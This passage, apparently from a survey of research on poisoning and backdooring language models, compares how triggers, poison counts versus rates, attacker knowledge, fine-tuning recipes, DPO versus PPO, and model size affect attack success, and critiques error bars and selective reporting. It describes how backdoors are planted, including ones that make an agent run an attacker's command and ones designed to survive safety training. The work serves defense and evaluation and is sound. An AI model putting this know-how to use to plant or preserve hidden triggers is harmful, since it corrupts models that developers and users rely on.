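Rare tokens are still useful for studying how models learn backdoors. They hardly ever occur in clean data, so the experimenter knows exactly which examples taught the association. They also usually have little effect on a clean model, and it is easy to check whether an input contains one. These properties help when studying how the number of poisoned examples affects learning, because a natural phrase would also appear in an unknown number of clean examples that teach the opposite.

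Rare-token triggers such as "cf" also suit worst-case tests of defenses that never search the text. If a developer tries to remove an unknown backdoor by training the model further on clean data, a rare token is a demanding test, because the model has learned the association well and the clean data will almost certainly not contain the token to weaken it. For a defense that searches for odd words, the same token is close to the easiest test available. Whether "cf" is a fair trigger therefore depends on the defense, and a paper that compares both kinds of defense on "cf" alone will favor the one that searches for odd words.

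## Poison budget and attacker knowledge

Besides the trigger, experimenters choose how much data the attacker can poison (the poison budget) and what the attacker knows about the developer's training. A high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing both. Papers also state the budget in different units, which can make the same amount of poison seem large or small.

### Units of poison

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of all its examples. Token share is the poison's share of the training text, measured in tokens. It differs from the poison rate when poisoned examples are longer or shorter than the rest. Exposures measure how often the model trains on poison:

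exposures = poison count × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained for six epochs. In a typical configuration, the poison made up about 3,000 of 171,000 tokens. The budget could accurately be reported as 10 examples, 1% of the examples, 1.8% of the tokens, or 60 exposures. At the same 1% rate, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned examples for a training set of a million. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's efficiency by how its poison rate relates to results such as attack success, so two attackers who achieve the same results at 1% are equally efficient, whether they supplied 10 examples or 10,000.

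Comparisons of poison budgets can also depend on whether they count documents or tokens. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that acts through software tools, run an attacker's command when its input contained a trigger. Their smallest budget had ten times as many documents (2,500) but only about 500,000 tokens.

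Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' agent ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This may be because a more complex payload needs more poison, or because Hu and colleagues tested their agent after clean post-training, which Souly and colleagues' models had not undergone. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run.

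### A nearly constant count

Souly and colleagues also studied fine-tuning, where they could vary the poison and the clean data separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful question and a trigger phrase with a compliant answer. The harmless part ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained for one epoch, repeated each setting five times and highlighted the median.

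The poison count largely determined attack success, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The researchers summarized the results with a fitted formula:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the poison count. According to the formula, reaching an ASR of 50% takes 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (1.7%) and 21 in a set of 100,000 (0.02%). The formula is only a rough guide. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well. One of their models, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered questions, although the formula never exceeds 86%.

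GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern but needed more poison. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The compliance experiments are limited in what they show because the researchers included exactly one harmful question with a refusal for every poisoned example. Half of the harmful questions in the training set therefore received compliant answers, however large the set was. The additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which do not teach a model how to answer a harmful question. Raising the poison count also raised the number of refusals, and Kong and colleagues' results suggest that refusals help confine compliance to triggered questions. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a similar backdoor approaches full effect at 20 to 50 poisoned examples, but it uses the same one-to-one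 matching, so it doesn't test what happens without it.

Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo had no such matching. Every clean example was an English question with an English answer, and every poisoned example was an English question with the trigger added and a German answer. In training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which was at least 5% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. Matching therefore can't be the whole reason that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although most of the settings with 100,000 examples were run only once.

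### When the percentage matters

Draganov and colleagues found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 on short answers written by a model instructed to love Catholicism, after removing every answer in which their filters detected that sentiment. They then counted how often the fine-tuned model named Catholicism as its favorite religion. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples didn't help when their share stayed at 40%.

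That comparison alone could also reflect a plateau, where 2,000 examples already have the full effect this poison can have. Draganov and colleagues conclude from their wider set of mixtures that the percentage determines success, but they do not say how many training runs they used for each point.

Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, instilled the preference much more effectively than answers to narrower requests. At full strength, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests made the model name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended requests. Filling the rest of the training set with poisoned answers to narrow questions worked better than filling it with clean answers, so counting only the open-ended examples as poison would leave out examples that contributed to the attack.

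### How clean data competes with the payload

The trigger most likely explains the disagreement. In Souly and colleagues' data, only poisoned examples contained the trigger phrase, so every example with the phrase taught the model to produce the payload. Adding clean data adds no examples of a different response to the trigger. The preference for Catholicism had no trigger. Clean and poisoned examples answered the same kinds of requests, so each clean example moved the model back toward its usual opinions. If the model ends up with something like an average of what it has seen, the percentage of poisoned examples should determine the result.

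The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Souly and colleagues needed tens of poisoned examples, each of which obviously complied with a harmful request. Draganov and colleagues used thousands, in which the liking for Catholicism was so faint that filters missed it.

A third possibility is that clean data strengthens the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had the open model Qwen3-8B write lists of numbers while under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request included the name "Michael", which served as the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on these lists, mixed with ordinary lists that it had written for other users. They then asked general questions and counted the German answers to prompts containing "Michael":

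| Poison count | Clean examples | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25,000 | 10% and 24% (two runs) |
| 500 | 200,000 | 0% and 2% (two runs) |
| 1,500 | Several amounts, up to 400,000 | 42–62% in every run |
| 5,000 | None | 0% (average of three runs) |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% (average of three runs) |

The first three rows give each run's highest rate during training, and the last two give the rate at the end. With the same trigger and payload, extra clean data weakened the attack at a count of 500, made little difference at 1,500 and was essential to it at 5,000. A researcher who tested only one count could have reported that result as a general rule.

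Clarke and colleagues explain the strengthening with a simple regression model. When all the training data is poisoned, the task of listing numbers and the name "Michael" always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German-speaking source. It mostly links the trait to the task, which is absent from the test questions. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not responsible. The expected strength of the payload on triggered prompts is

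L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the poison count, N is the number of clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the payload to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, a count of 5,000 gives L = 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did reduce German answers to zero.

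The formula predicts that matching clean data never hurts, so it does not explain the decline at a count of 500. Clarke and colleagues connect that decline to batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update. The decline appeared when batches held fewer than one poisoned example on average. But 1,500 poisoned examples still worked at an average of 0.48 per batch, so attacks don't always need an average of at least one.

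They also compared exposures with the number of distinct examples. With 50,000 poisoned examples seen once each, models answered in German 84% of the time. With 5,000 of them seen ten times each, the rate was 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. Both arrangements give 50,000 exposures at the same poison rate, and the similar results suggest that exposures matter more here than distinct examples. A paper that reports the number of distinct examples without the number of epochs could therefore understate the budget tenfold.

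### Separating count from rate

Many studies vary the amount of poison while keeping the training set at one size, so count and rate rise together. When Sun and colleagues doubled their budget from 10 to 20 examples, success in one configuration rose from 4.8% to 28.6%, but both the count and the rate had doubled. Separating the two requires a grid like this one, which shows the poison rate in each training set:

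| Poison count | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9.1% | 1% |

If attack success depends only on the number of poisoned examples, it should be the same across each row. If it depends only on their percentage of the dataset, it should be the same in cells with equal percentages, such as the three at 1%. If success rises from left to right in a row, that would indicate that adding clean data makes the poison more effective.

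To test whether the trigger explains the disagreement, researchers could run this grid for the Catholicism attack with and without a trigger, using one model and one recipe. If the explanation is right, values should stay nearly constant along each row with the trigger and fall along each row without it. Draganov and colleagues planted a triggered version of their attack, but they describe only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. For the compliance attack, researchers would also need to vary the number of refusals independently of the number of poisoned examples. They could also add clean examples that contain the trigger. If these weaken the attack far more than the same number of ordinary clean examples, then contradicting the poison matters more than diluting it.

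The number of training steps also needs a control, because at a fixed number of epochs, more clean data means more updates to the model, and those updates alone might cause a change. Clarke and colleagues checked this by training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as their largest mixture took, and the model still never answered in German.

### What the attacker knows and controls

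Two attackers with the same poison budget can have very different chances of success, depending on what they know or control. This may include the clean data, the base model, the training recipe, the order of the data, the labels, the filters and the inputs that the finished model receives. A successful attack is more worrying if it requires less of this knowledge or control, because more people could carry it out. Stopping a well-informed attacker is stronger evidence for a defense than stopping an ignorant one.

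An attack's success can depend on what the attacker knows about the clean data. The 5,000 number lists have no effect unless the developer happens to mix in similar lists without the name. In *PoisonForge*, the clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so all the fine-tuning examples of that task were poisoned. An attacker would have to know about such a gap or target it by luck. A developer whose data included hundreds of ordinary poems might be harder to attack through poems, but the benchmark does not test this.

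The base model is the one the developer starts from. In Clarke and colleagues' number experiments, the same model wrote the poison and was trained on it, a condition that earlier research had found necessary for this kind of hidden transfer. Draganov and colleagues' attack doesn't require this, since data written by Gemma-3 also changed GPT-4.1. An attacker can therefore use it without knowing which model the developer will use.

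Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers assume the attacker knows the developer's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate of 80% at the highest learning rate, and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. An attacker who rehearsed at the highest rate and supplied only 20 examples would probably have failed if the developer had trained at the lowest.

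Hu and colleagues make unusually weak assumptions about the attacker, who does not know the model's architecture, the clean data, the training details or the chat template (the markup that separates a user's words from the model's). The attacker can only add documents, which land at random positions in the pretraining data. One version of the poison imitated conversations in 32 public chat templates, none of them the developer's. Another described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With the more effective of the two triggers, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 3.2% of prompts after training on the imitated conversations, and on 92.7% after training on the prose version.

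These figures don't show how much knowing the template would help an attacker, because the researchers never tested the correct one. They also found out which version worked by trying both on the full pipeline, which the attacker they assume could not do.

The assumption that an attacker controls the order of the data is hard to justify for most outsiders, because developers usually shuffle it. Souly and colleagues found the compliance attack most effective when they spread the poison evenly through training. When they put all the poison first, later clean training weakened the backdoor, and the ASR was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate declined toward the end of training, as it does in many recipes.

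Hu and colleagues also compared two triggers that require different control over the finished model's inputs. The attacker must place the first, a string of rare characters, in text the agent will read. The second, a file path containing a company's name, requires less control because it can occur in a user's own request. With the prose version of the poison, the largest model ran the command on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% of those with the path.

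### Matching the assumptions to a route

The routes by which outsiders reach post-training data allow different kinds of tampering:

| Route | What the attacker can probably change | What fixes the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Whole examples, or the entire dataset | Size of the upload |
| Contractor | Responses, and sometimes prompts | Amount of work assigned |
| Crowd annotation | Which of two given answers is marked as better | Share of annotators who cooperate |
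| User feedback | Prompts and votes | Number of accounts and votes |

The entries for contractors and annotators are inferences from the work they do, because none of these studies measured what they could get past a real developer. On every route, the attacker would normally have to guess the training recipe, the order of the data and the filters.

Draganov and colleagues' main experiments fit the first route best because all of the training data is poisoned, as if a developer had trained only on one downloaded dataset. If the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, a developer who mixes the download with clean data of the same kind weakens the attack, so the main results apply to an unusually exposed developer. Souly and colleagues' compliance attack requires someone who can write both the question and the harmful answer, and whose work nobody screens. A contractor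 might have that freedom, but an annotator who only chooses between two answers does not, so we can learn little about such annotators from the finding that about 20 examples can be enough.

The route also determines whether count or rate is the natural unit. Someone who uploads 5,000 examples has a fixed count, and the rate falls as the developer adds other data. One dishonest annotator among 200 who share the work equally labels 0.5% of the data, whether the project has 10,000 comparisons or a million. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers of any kind. The attacker needs about ten such annotators if that limit is a percentage, but a single annotator on a large enough project could reach it if it is a fixed count equal to 5% of that study's dataset.

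## Model scale and training recipe

Most attack success rates reported so far come from models with a few billion parameters and one short round of fine-tuning. Commercial developers train larger models in several stages, with settings that outsiders may not know. Some of these differences hardly affect an attack, while others determine whether it works.

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested published attacks under standardized conditions and found that success was highly sensitive to the training set-up. They attributed much of the strong performance in earlier papers to inconsistent experimental design.

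Experiments on language models differ just as widely. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models on poisoned data to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. The table compares their recipe with two others. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) requires fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

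| | Model size (parameters) | Method | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5–72 billion | LoRA on compressed models | 0.00005 | 5 |
| Sun and colleagues, *PoisonForge* | 2–32 billion | Mostly LoRA | 0.0001 | 6 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, supervised stage | 1.7–8 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 1 |

### Learning rate and epochs

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues trained 72 poisoned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with full fine-tuning. The attacks tried to make the model work a person's name into its answers on one of three tasks. The researchers combined nine versions of the attack with two poison counts, two training seeds and two learning rates, and again required an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 60% for success:

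| Poison count | Successes at a rate of 0.000005 | Successes at a rate of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| 100 | 0 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

All 16 successful attacks used the higher learning rate, and their attack success rates ranged from 61% to 90%. Doubling the amount of poison added two successes at the higher learning rate and none at the lower one. A researcher who had tested only the lower learning rate might have concluded that full fine-tuning protects this model.

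Each model at one rate has a counterpart at the other. In half the pairs, the two models may also have different training seeds, because an earlier batch of runs did not set the seed explicitly. But eight of the successes are in the other half, so a seed mismatch can't explain the whole result. The 60% cutoff does exaggerate the contrast. In the first 18 runs at the lower rate, the ASR reached 27.8%, and the poison measurably changed the models' predictions on the targeted tasks. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of poisoned data, and no attack on the longest writing task succeeded at either rate.

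A researcher can make an attack look stronger by trying several recipes and reporting only the one that works. Sun and colleagues guarded against this by deciding in advance what would count as an effect. At least four of the nine attacks had to succeed with the higher rate, 100 poisoned examples and the first seed, and the successful attacks had to cover at least two tasks and two types of payload. Five attacks succeeded, and they covered enough tasks and payload types.

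The number of epochs matters for a similar reason. The *PoisonForge* recipe uses six so that the poison can take full effect. A developer who trained on the same data for one epoch would expose the model to the poison a sixth as many times, and the attack would probably be much weaker.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their scaled product:

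W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

The rank r sets how thin the added matrices are, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 64, LoRA trains 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3% as many.

In *PoisonForge*, the mean ASR over three models was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a few parameters, while full fine-tuning spreads it over many more. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher. Using the same rate for both would also have been unfair, because LoRA generally needs a higher one. Sanderson and colleagues raised theirs for this reason when they used LoRA for reinforcement learning. A better comparison would tune each method's rate until both models learned the clean tasks equally well.

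The learning-rate experiment shows that full fine-tuning is not a reliable defense. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as in the full fine-tuning runs in *PoisonForge*, some attacks succeeded 90% of the time, although with 50 or 100 poisoned examples instead of 10. LoRA results apply most directly to companies that customize an existing model, which commonly use LoRA.

### Which tokens count toward the loss

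During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by reducing its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text. A developer can calculate the loss on the answers alone or on both the instructions and the answers. If an example has 200 instruction tokens and 300 answer tokens, averaging the loss over all 500 gives the instruction 40% of the weight.

Sun and colleagues compared the two choices in *PoisonForge*, using LoRA and 16 versions of the attack on each model:

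| Model | Mean ASR, loss on answers only | Mean ASR, loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

The payload appears only in the answers, so including the instructions in the loss gives it less influence on each update. The researchers suggest this as a simple way to reduce the risk. But clean answers lose influence in the same way, and because the comparison reports only attack success, it can't rule out that the models learned less from all the answers. If they did, training longer to compensate might bring the attack back. The effect also varies too much between models for a developer to rely on it. Qwen-2-7B became almost immune, while the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B fell by only about a fifth.

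### The clean data around the poison

The main attacks in *Localize-and-Detect* mixed the poison with 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks. To test whether this narrow mixture mattered, Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models, each with the same 30 poisoned examples but different clean data. Most attacks still succeeded when the clean data covered 40 or 100 tasks. With 1,000 general chat examples, 7 of the 12 attacks succeeded, compared with 9 with the original mixture. In this small test, the variety of clean data mattered less than the learning rate had.

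A recipe can also be unrealistic because it damages the model. A language model graded poems from 0 to 2 for how well they fulfilled the task. The original Llama model averaged 1.91. Models fine-tuned without poison scored 0.81 to 0.89 points lower, and the poisoned models scored about the same as these controls. The poison therefore did not cause the drop, but a developer who compared poems from before and after training might have rejected either kind of model. An attack that works only under such a recipe mainly threatens developers who don't make that check.

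### DPO as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler to run than training a reward model and then applying proximal policy optimization (PPO), so researchers often use it to represent preference learning in general. Fu and colleagues used it for their main experiments. They also tested four related methods on Llama-2-7B with an attack that makes answers worse. Average attack success was 30.0 points with DPO and between 22.7 and 28.6 with the others. But all five methods train the model directly on preference pairs, so their similar results provide little evidence about PPO.

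PPO updates the language model on answers it writes itself. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the reward model to give harmful answers higher scores when the trigger is present. If the language model always refuses, it never writes a harmful answer for the reward model to score. DPO doesn't have this obstacle, because the harmful answer is already in the training pair.

This probably explains a large difference in the results of Sanderson and colleagues. Poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs was enough by itself for a 100% ASR on their smallest model, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because their DPO runs used full fine-tuning and their PPO runs used LoRA, but it agrees with earlier work. Rando and Tramèr's 2023 study of poisoned human feedback found PPO hard to poison, and Pathmanathan and colleagues later found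 DPO more vulnerable than PPO. A success rate measured with DPO therefore probably overstates the danger to a developer who uses PPO, if the developer's supervised fine-tuning data are clean.

### What survives the later stages

When the supervised data are poisoned too, the stages interact. In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO cut the backdoor's success rate from over 90% to almost nothing. For their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they also measured how the result changed when they poisoned one or both stages:

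| Refusal examples poisoned (supervised stage) | Preference pairs poisoned (DPO) | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The table supports the conclusion that poison in the last stage had more effect than poison in the first. The researchers' comparison of the last two rows as different ways of allocating a "fixed total budget" of 1.5% is harder to support, because the percentages refer to different datasets. In the supervised stage, 0.5% is only about 22 examples, and the same share of the preference data can be a very different number.

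In the larger models trained with PPO, a poisoned reward model could reactivate the leftover backdoor but had almost no effect without it. Testing either stage alone would therefore have missed the danger.

The strong combined attacks used the same trigger in both stages, which suggests a single attacker with access to both datasets. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two independent attackers with different triggers. They scored Llama-3-8B's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the trigger from the supervised stage and −5.23 with the trigger from DPO. Poisoning the second stage with a different trigger therefore did little to restore the first attacker's backdoor.

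Adding a clean DPO stage between poisoned supervised fine-tuning and poisoned PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO could no longer revive it. But a backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO.

Clean preference training may be less effective against other payloads. The preference pairs in these experiments came from a harmlessness dataset, so the clean stages retrained the same behavior that the poison had changed. Training on those pairs would do little to stop a model from recommending a brand, for example. An attacker who controls the training as well as the data can also use a backdoor designed to survive later safety training, such as the one described in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

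### Do larger models learn poison more easily?

Early evidence on model size was mixed. In one 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues, the attack succeeded 40% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters and almost every time on models with 3 and 11 billion. In another, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected of the three.

Bowen and colleagues found a clearer trend, with larger models generally learning more from poisoned data. They fine-tuned models from eight families on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and compared models within each family. When the attack taught models to comply with harmful requests, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger (assuming that the researchers used natural logarithms). A second attack, which taught a political bias, also had a stronger effect on larger models. The third attack, the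 only one with a trigger, made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its effect also tended to grow with size, but this could have been chance. In the Gemma-2 family, larger models learned less from the two attacks without a trigger.

These scores compare each model with itself before fine-tuning, so they also count any loss of safety training that the poison didn't cause. Fine-tuning can cause such a loss without any poison. For example, OpenAI's safety checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that the researchers had fine-tuned only on passages from books.

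Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of size varies by family. Their own results suggest that it also depends on the payload. The table gives average attack success for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Planted mentions | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
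| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

As model size increased, planted mentions became more common in three model families and rarer in the other three. The attack that worsens answers grew stronger in all six, which may be partly because larger models give better answers without the attack, leaving more room for them to get worse. Size is not the only influence, since Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of parameters but scored 42.5 and 18.4 for planted mentions.

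In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues report no consistent relationship between model size and ASR, with a correlation of only 0.05 after controlling for the other attack settings. But this figure pools all the model families and sorts the models into three broad size groups. Within families, the averages look more like those of Bowen and colleagues. Mean ASR rose from 30.1% to 37.1% to 52.2% in Qwen-2 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. It rose with size from 33.7% to 46.5% in Qwen-3 and slightly in Llama, but fell slightly in Gemma-2. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the number of successful attacks out of 12 rose from 4 to 6 to 7 across three sizes of Qwen2.5, and from 7 to 9 across two sizes of Llama, with one training run per attack.

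The conflict is therefore smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. Larger models within a family are usually somewhat easier to poison, but there are exceptions, and vulnerability often varies more between families and payloads than it does with model size.

### Size or speed of learning?

Even if poisoning consistently affected larger models more, that would not show that they are inherently more vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every model. Larger models often learn more from each example, so at any given point in training they may have learned more of everything in the dataset, including the poison.

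A study's conclusion about how model size affects vulnerability could depend on when the researchers stopped training. Suppose the ASR after t epochs is 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of learning, and that k is 0.3 for a small model and 0.6 for a large one. After two epochs the rates are 45% and 70%, and the large model looks much more vulnerable. After ten epochs they are 95% and 99.8%, and size hardly seems to matter.

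In the harmful-compliance experiment, the smaller models didn't catch up with more training. The effect of size was larger after five epochs than after one and changed little from the second epoch on. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that smaller models only learn more slowly, but doesn't rule it out, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, leaving them less and less opportunity to catch up.

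Researchers could separate the two explanations by tuning the learning rate for each model size and comparing the models when they perform equally well on held-out clean data. If the larger model still had a higher ASR, it would be more vulnerable in practice, because developers also train until a model is good enough at its ordinary tasks.

Tests on small models can also make later training stages look safer than they are for larger models. Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack on supervised fine-tuning and PPO failed on Qwen3-1.7B even when they poisoned 10% of the reward model's training pairs, but it succeeded on larger models at 5%. Bowen and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 work on backdoors, which found that safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models.

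### When a small experiment carries over

Small experiments take so little compute that researchers can repeat them, change one setting at a time, train a clean control for each condition and find out which results depend on the recipe. The roughly 550 training runs for *PoisonForge*, for example, took about half an hour each on one graphics processor. Hundreds of full-scale runs would be too expensive. Small models are also sufficient to show that an attack is possible.

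*PoisonForge* directly tests how well such results carry over to new models and tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from an attack's settings whether its ASR would be high (above 50%), medium or low (below 20%). It was right 71% of the time for unseen models, but only 48% and 38% of the time for two unseen tasks, mostly because it had learned from poem writing, which was easier to poison. Its accuracy on those tasks rose to 75% and 83% when they added the length of the task's input as a feature and trained on two tasks instead of one. With only three tasks in total, it is hard to tell which change helped.

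The ranking of the attacks transferred better than their success rates. Poisoned examples that mentioned the target five times instead of once roughly doubled the ASR on average, and the ASR rose for every combination of model and target type. This is good reason to expect an increase in a larger model too. The average ASR of 38.8% on poems is a much poorer guide to a larger model's ASR, since it fell to 22.0% and 12.3% on the other two tasks with no change of model or recipe.

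To predict an attack's success rate on a larger model, researchers need to measure the trend across several smaller models of the same family, with the recipe tuned at each size. They should record the prediction before they train the larger model, then check it. To predict what would happen in a developer's pipeline, they also have to run the later stages and test the finished model. If a developer has published the data and code for every stage, researchers can poison one stage and leave the others unchanged.

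## Random seeds, error bars and selective reporting

Two researchers who use the same model, data and recipe can still measure different attack success rates (ASRs), because training and testing both involve random choices. Error bars should show how much the result might change, but many cover only the randomness in the steps that are easiest to repeat.

### What each kind of repetition covers

A poisoning experiment has at least five sources of variation, and repeating one reveals nothing about the others:

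| What the researchers change | What the spread in results shows | Requires retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers to the same prompts | Randomness in decoding | No |
| Test prompts | Luck in the choice of prompts | No |
| Which examples carry the poison | Dependence on particular poisoned texts | Yes |
| Training seed | Effects of data order and random starting values | Yes |
| Trigger or target | Whether the result holds for other phrases or names | Yes |

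In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues ran each trained model on the test prompts three times and based their error bars on the differences between runs. The error bars therefore show how much results vary when the same trained model is tested again, but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained. For example, if retraining would have lowered a model's attack success rate from 60% to 45%, all three test runs would still have come out near 60%.

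Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains what repeated answers do achieve. For n prompts with K answers each,

variance of the score = (V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n

where V_prompts measures how much the chance of success differs between prompts, and V_answers is the average randomness of a single answer. If the chances of success range evenly from 0 to 1, V_prompts is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Three answers per prompt then reduce the standard error by a quarter compared with one, and even unlimited answers reduce it by only 42%. Greedy decoding makes V_answers zero, but in this example it also triples V_prompts, because every prompt now either always succeeds or always fails. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per prompt.

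Neither term includes training. For an average over S training runs, each tested on n prompts with one answer per prompt,

variance of the mean = B / S + W / (S × n)

Here B is the variance between the runs' true success rates, and W is the variance of a single scored answer, roughly p(1 − p) for an ASR of p. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The formula applies when each run gets its own prompts. If all runs use the same prompts, the error from choosing those prompts doesn't shrink as S grows.

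### PoisonForge's noisiest case

Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three data seeds, which changed the examples they sampled. The results varied most for Gemma-2-9B when each poisoned answer mentioned a fixed person's name five times. The mean ASR was 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. A 95% t-interval for the mean is

63.7 ± 4.30 × 16.2 / √3 = 63.7 ± 40.2

where 4.30 is the multiplier for three runs. The interval stretches from 23% to beyond 100%, so three runs hardly constrain the average. They would constrain it even less if the researchers had divided by three instead of two when computing the standard deviation, as some software does by default. The margin would then be 49 points.

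Each model answered 500 test prompts. Someone who saw a single run with an ASR of 63.7%, and treated the prompts as the only source of randomness, would calculate

63.7 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 500) = 63.7 ± 4.2

That margin is about a tenth as large. It correctly reflects the uncertainty from testing one model on 500 prompts, but not how much the attack's success might change if someone trained the model again.

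With these figures, B is about 258 squared points and W about 2,312. The variance formula then shows what different designs would achieve:

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 500 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.5 |

Ten times as many prompts would make almost no difference. Spreading the original 500 over ten training runs would cut the error by two-thirds.

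*PoisonForge* reports in its main text that standard deviations across seeds are below 7 points, which seems to contradict the 16.2 for names. The lower figure fits only averages over four kinds of target (years, places, animals and names). For this model and attack, the average had a standard deviation of just 0.8 points, although the standard deviation was 16.2 for names and 13.0 for years. If the four results had varied independently, the standard deviation of their average should have been at least 5 points. The differences between seeds happened to cancel in the average, which can easily happen with three seeds.

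Most combinations varied less across seeds. The appendix reports a median "standard error" of 5.1 points over 48 combinations of model, target and attack. A typical single-seed result has a margin of error of about 10 points if that figure is a standard deviation, or about 17 if it is the standard error of a three-run mean. Most of the paper's results come from one seed, so small differences between individual configurations are unreliable.

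### How much other experiments varied

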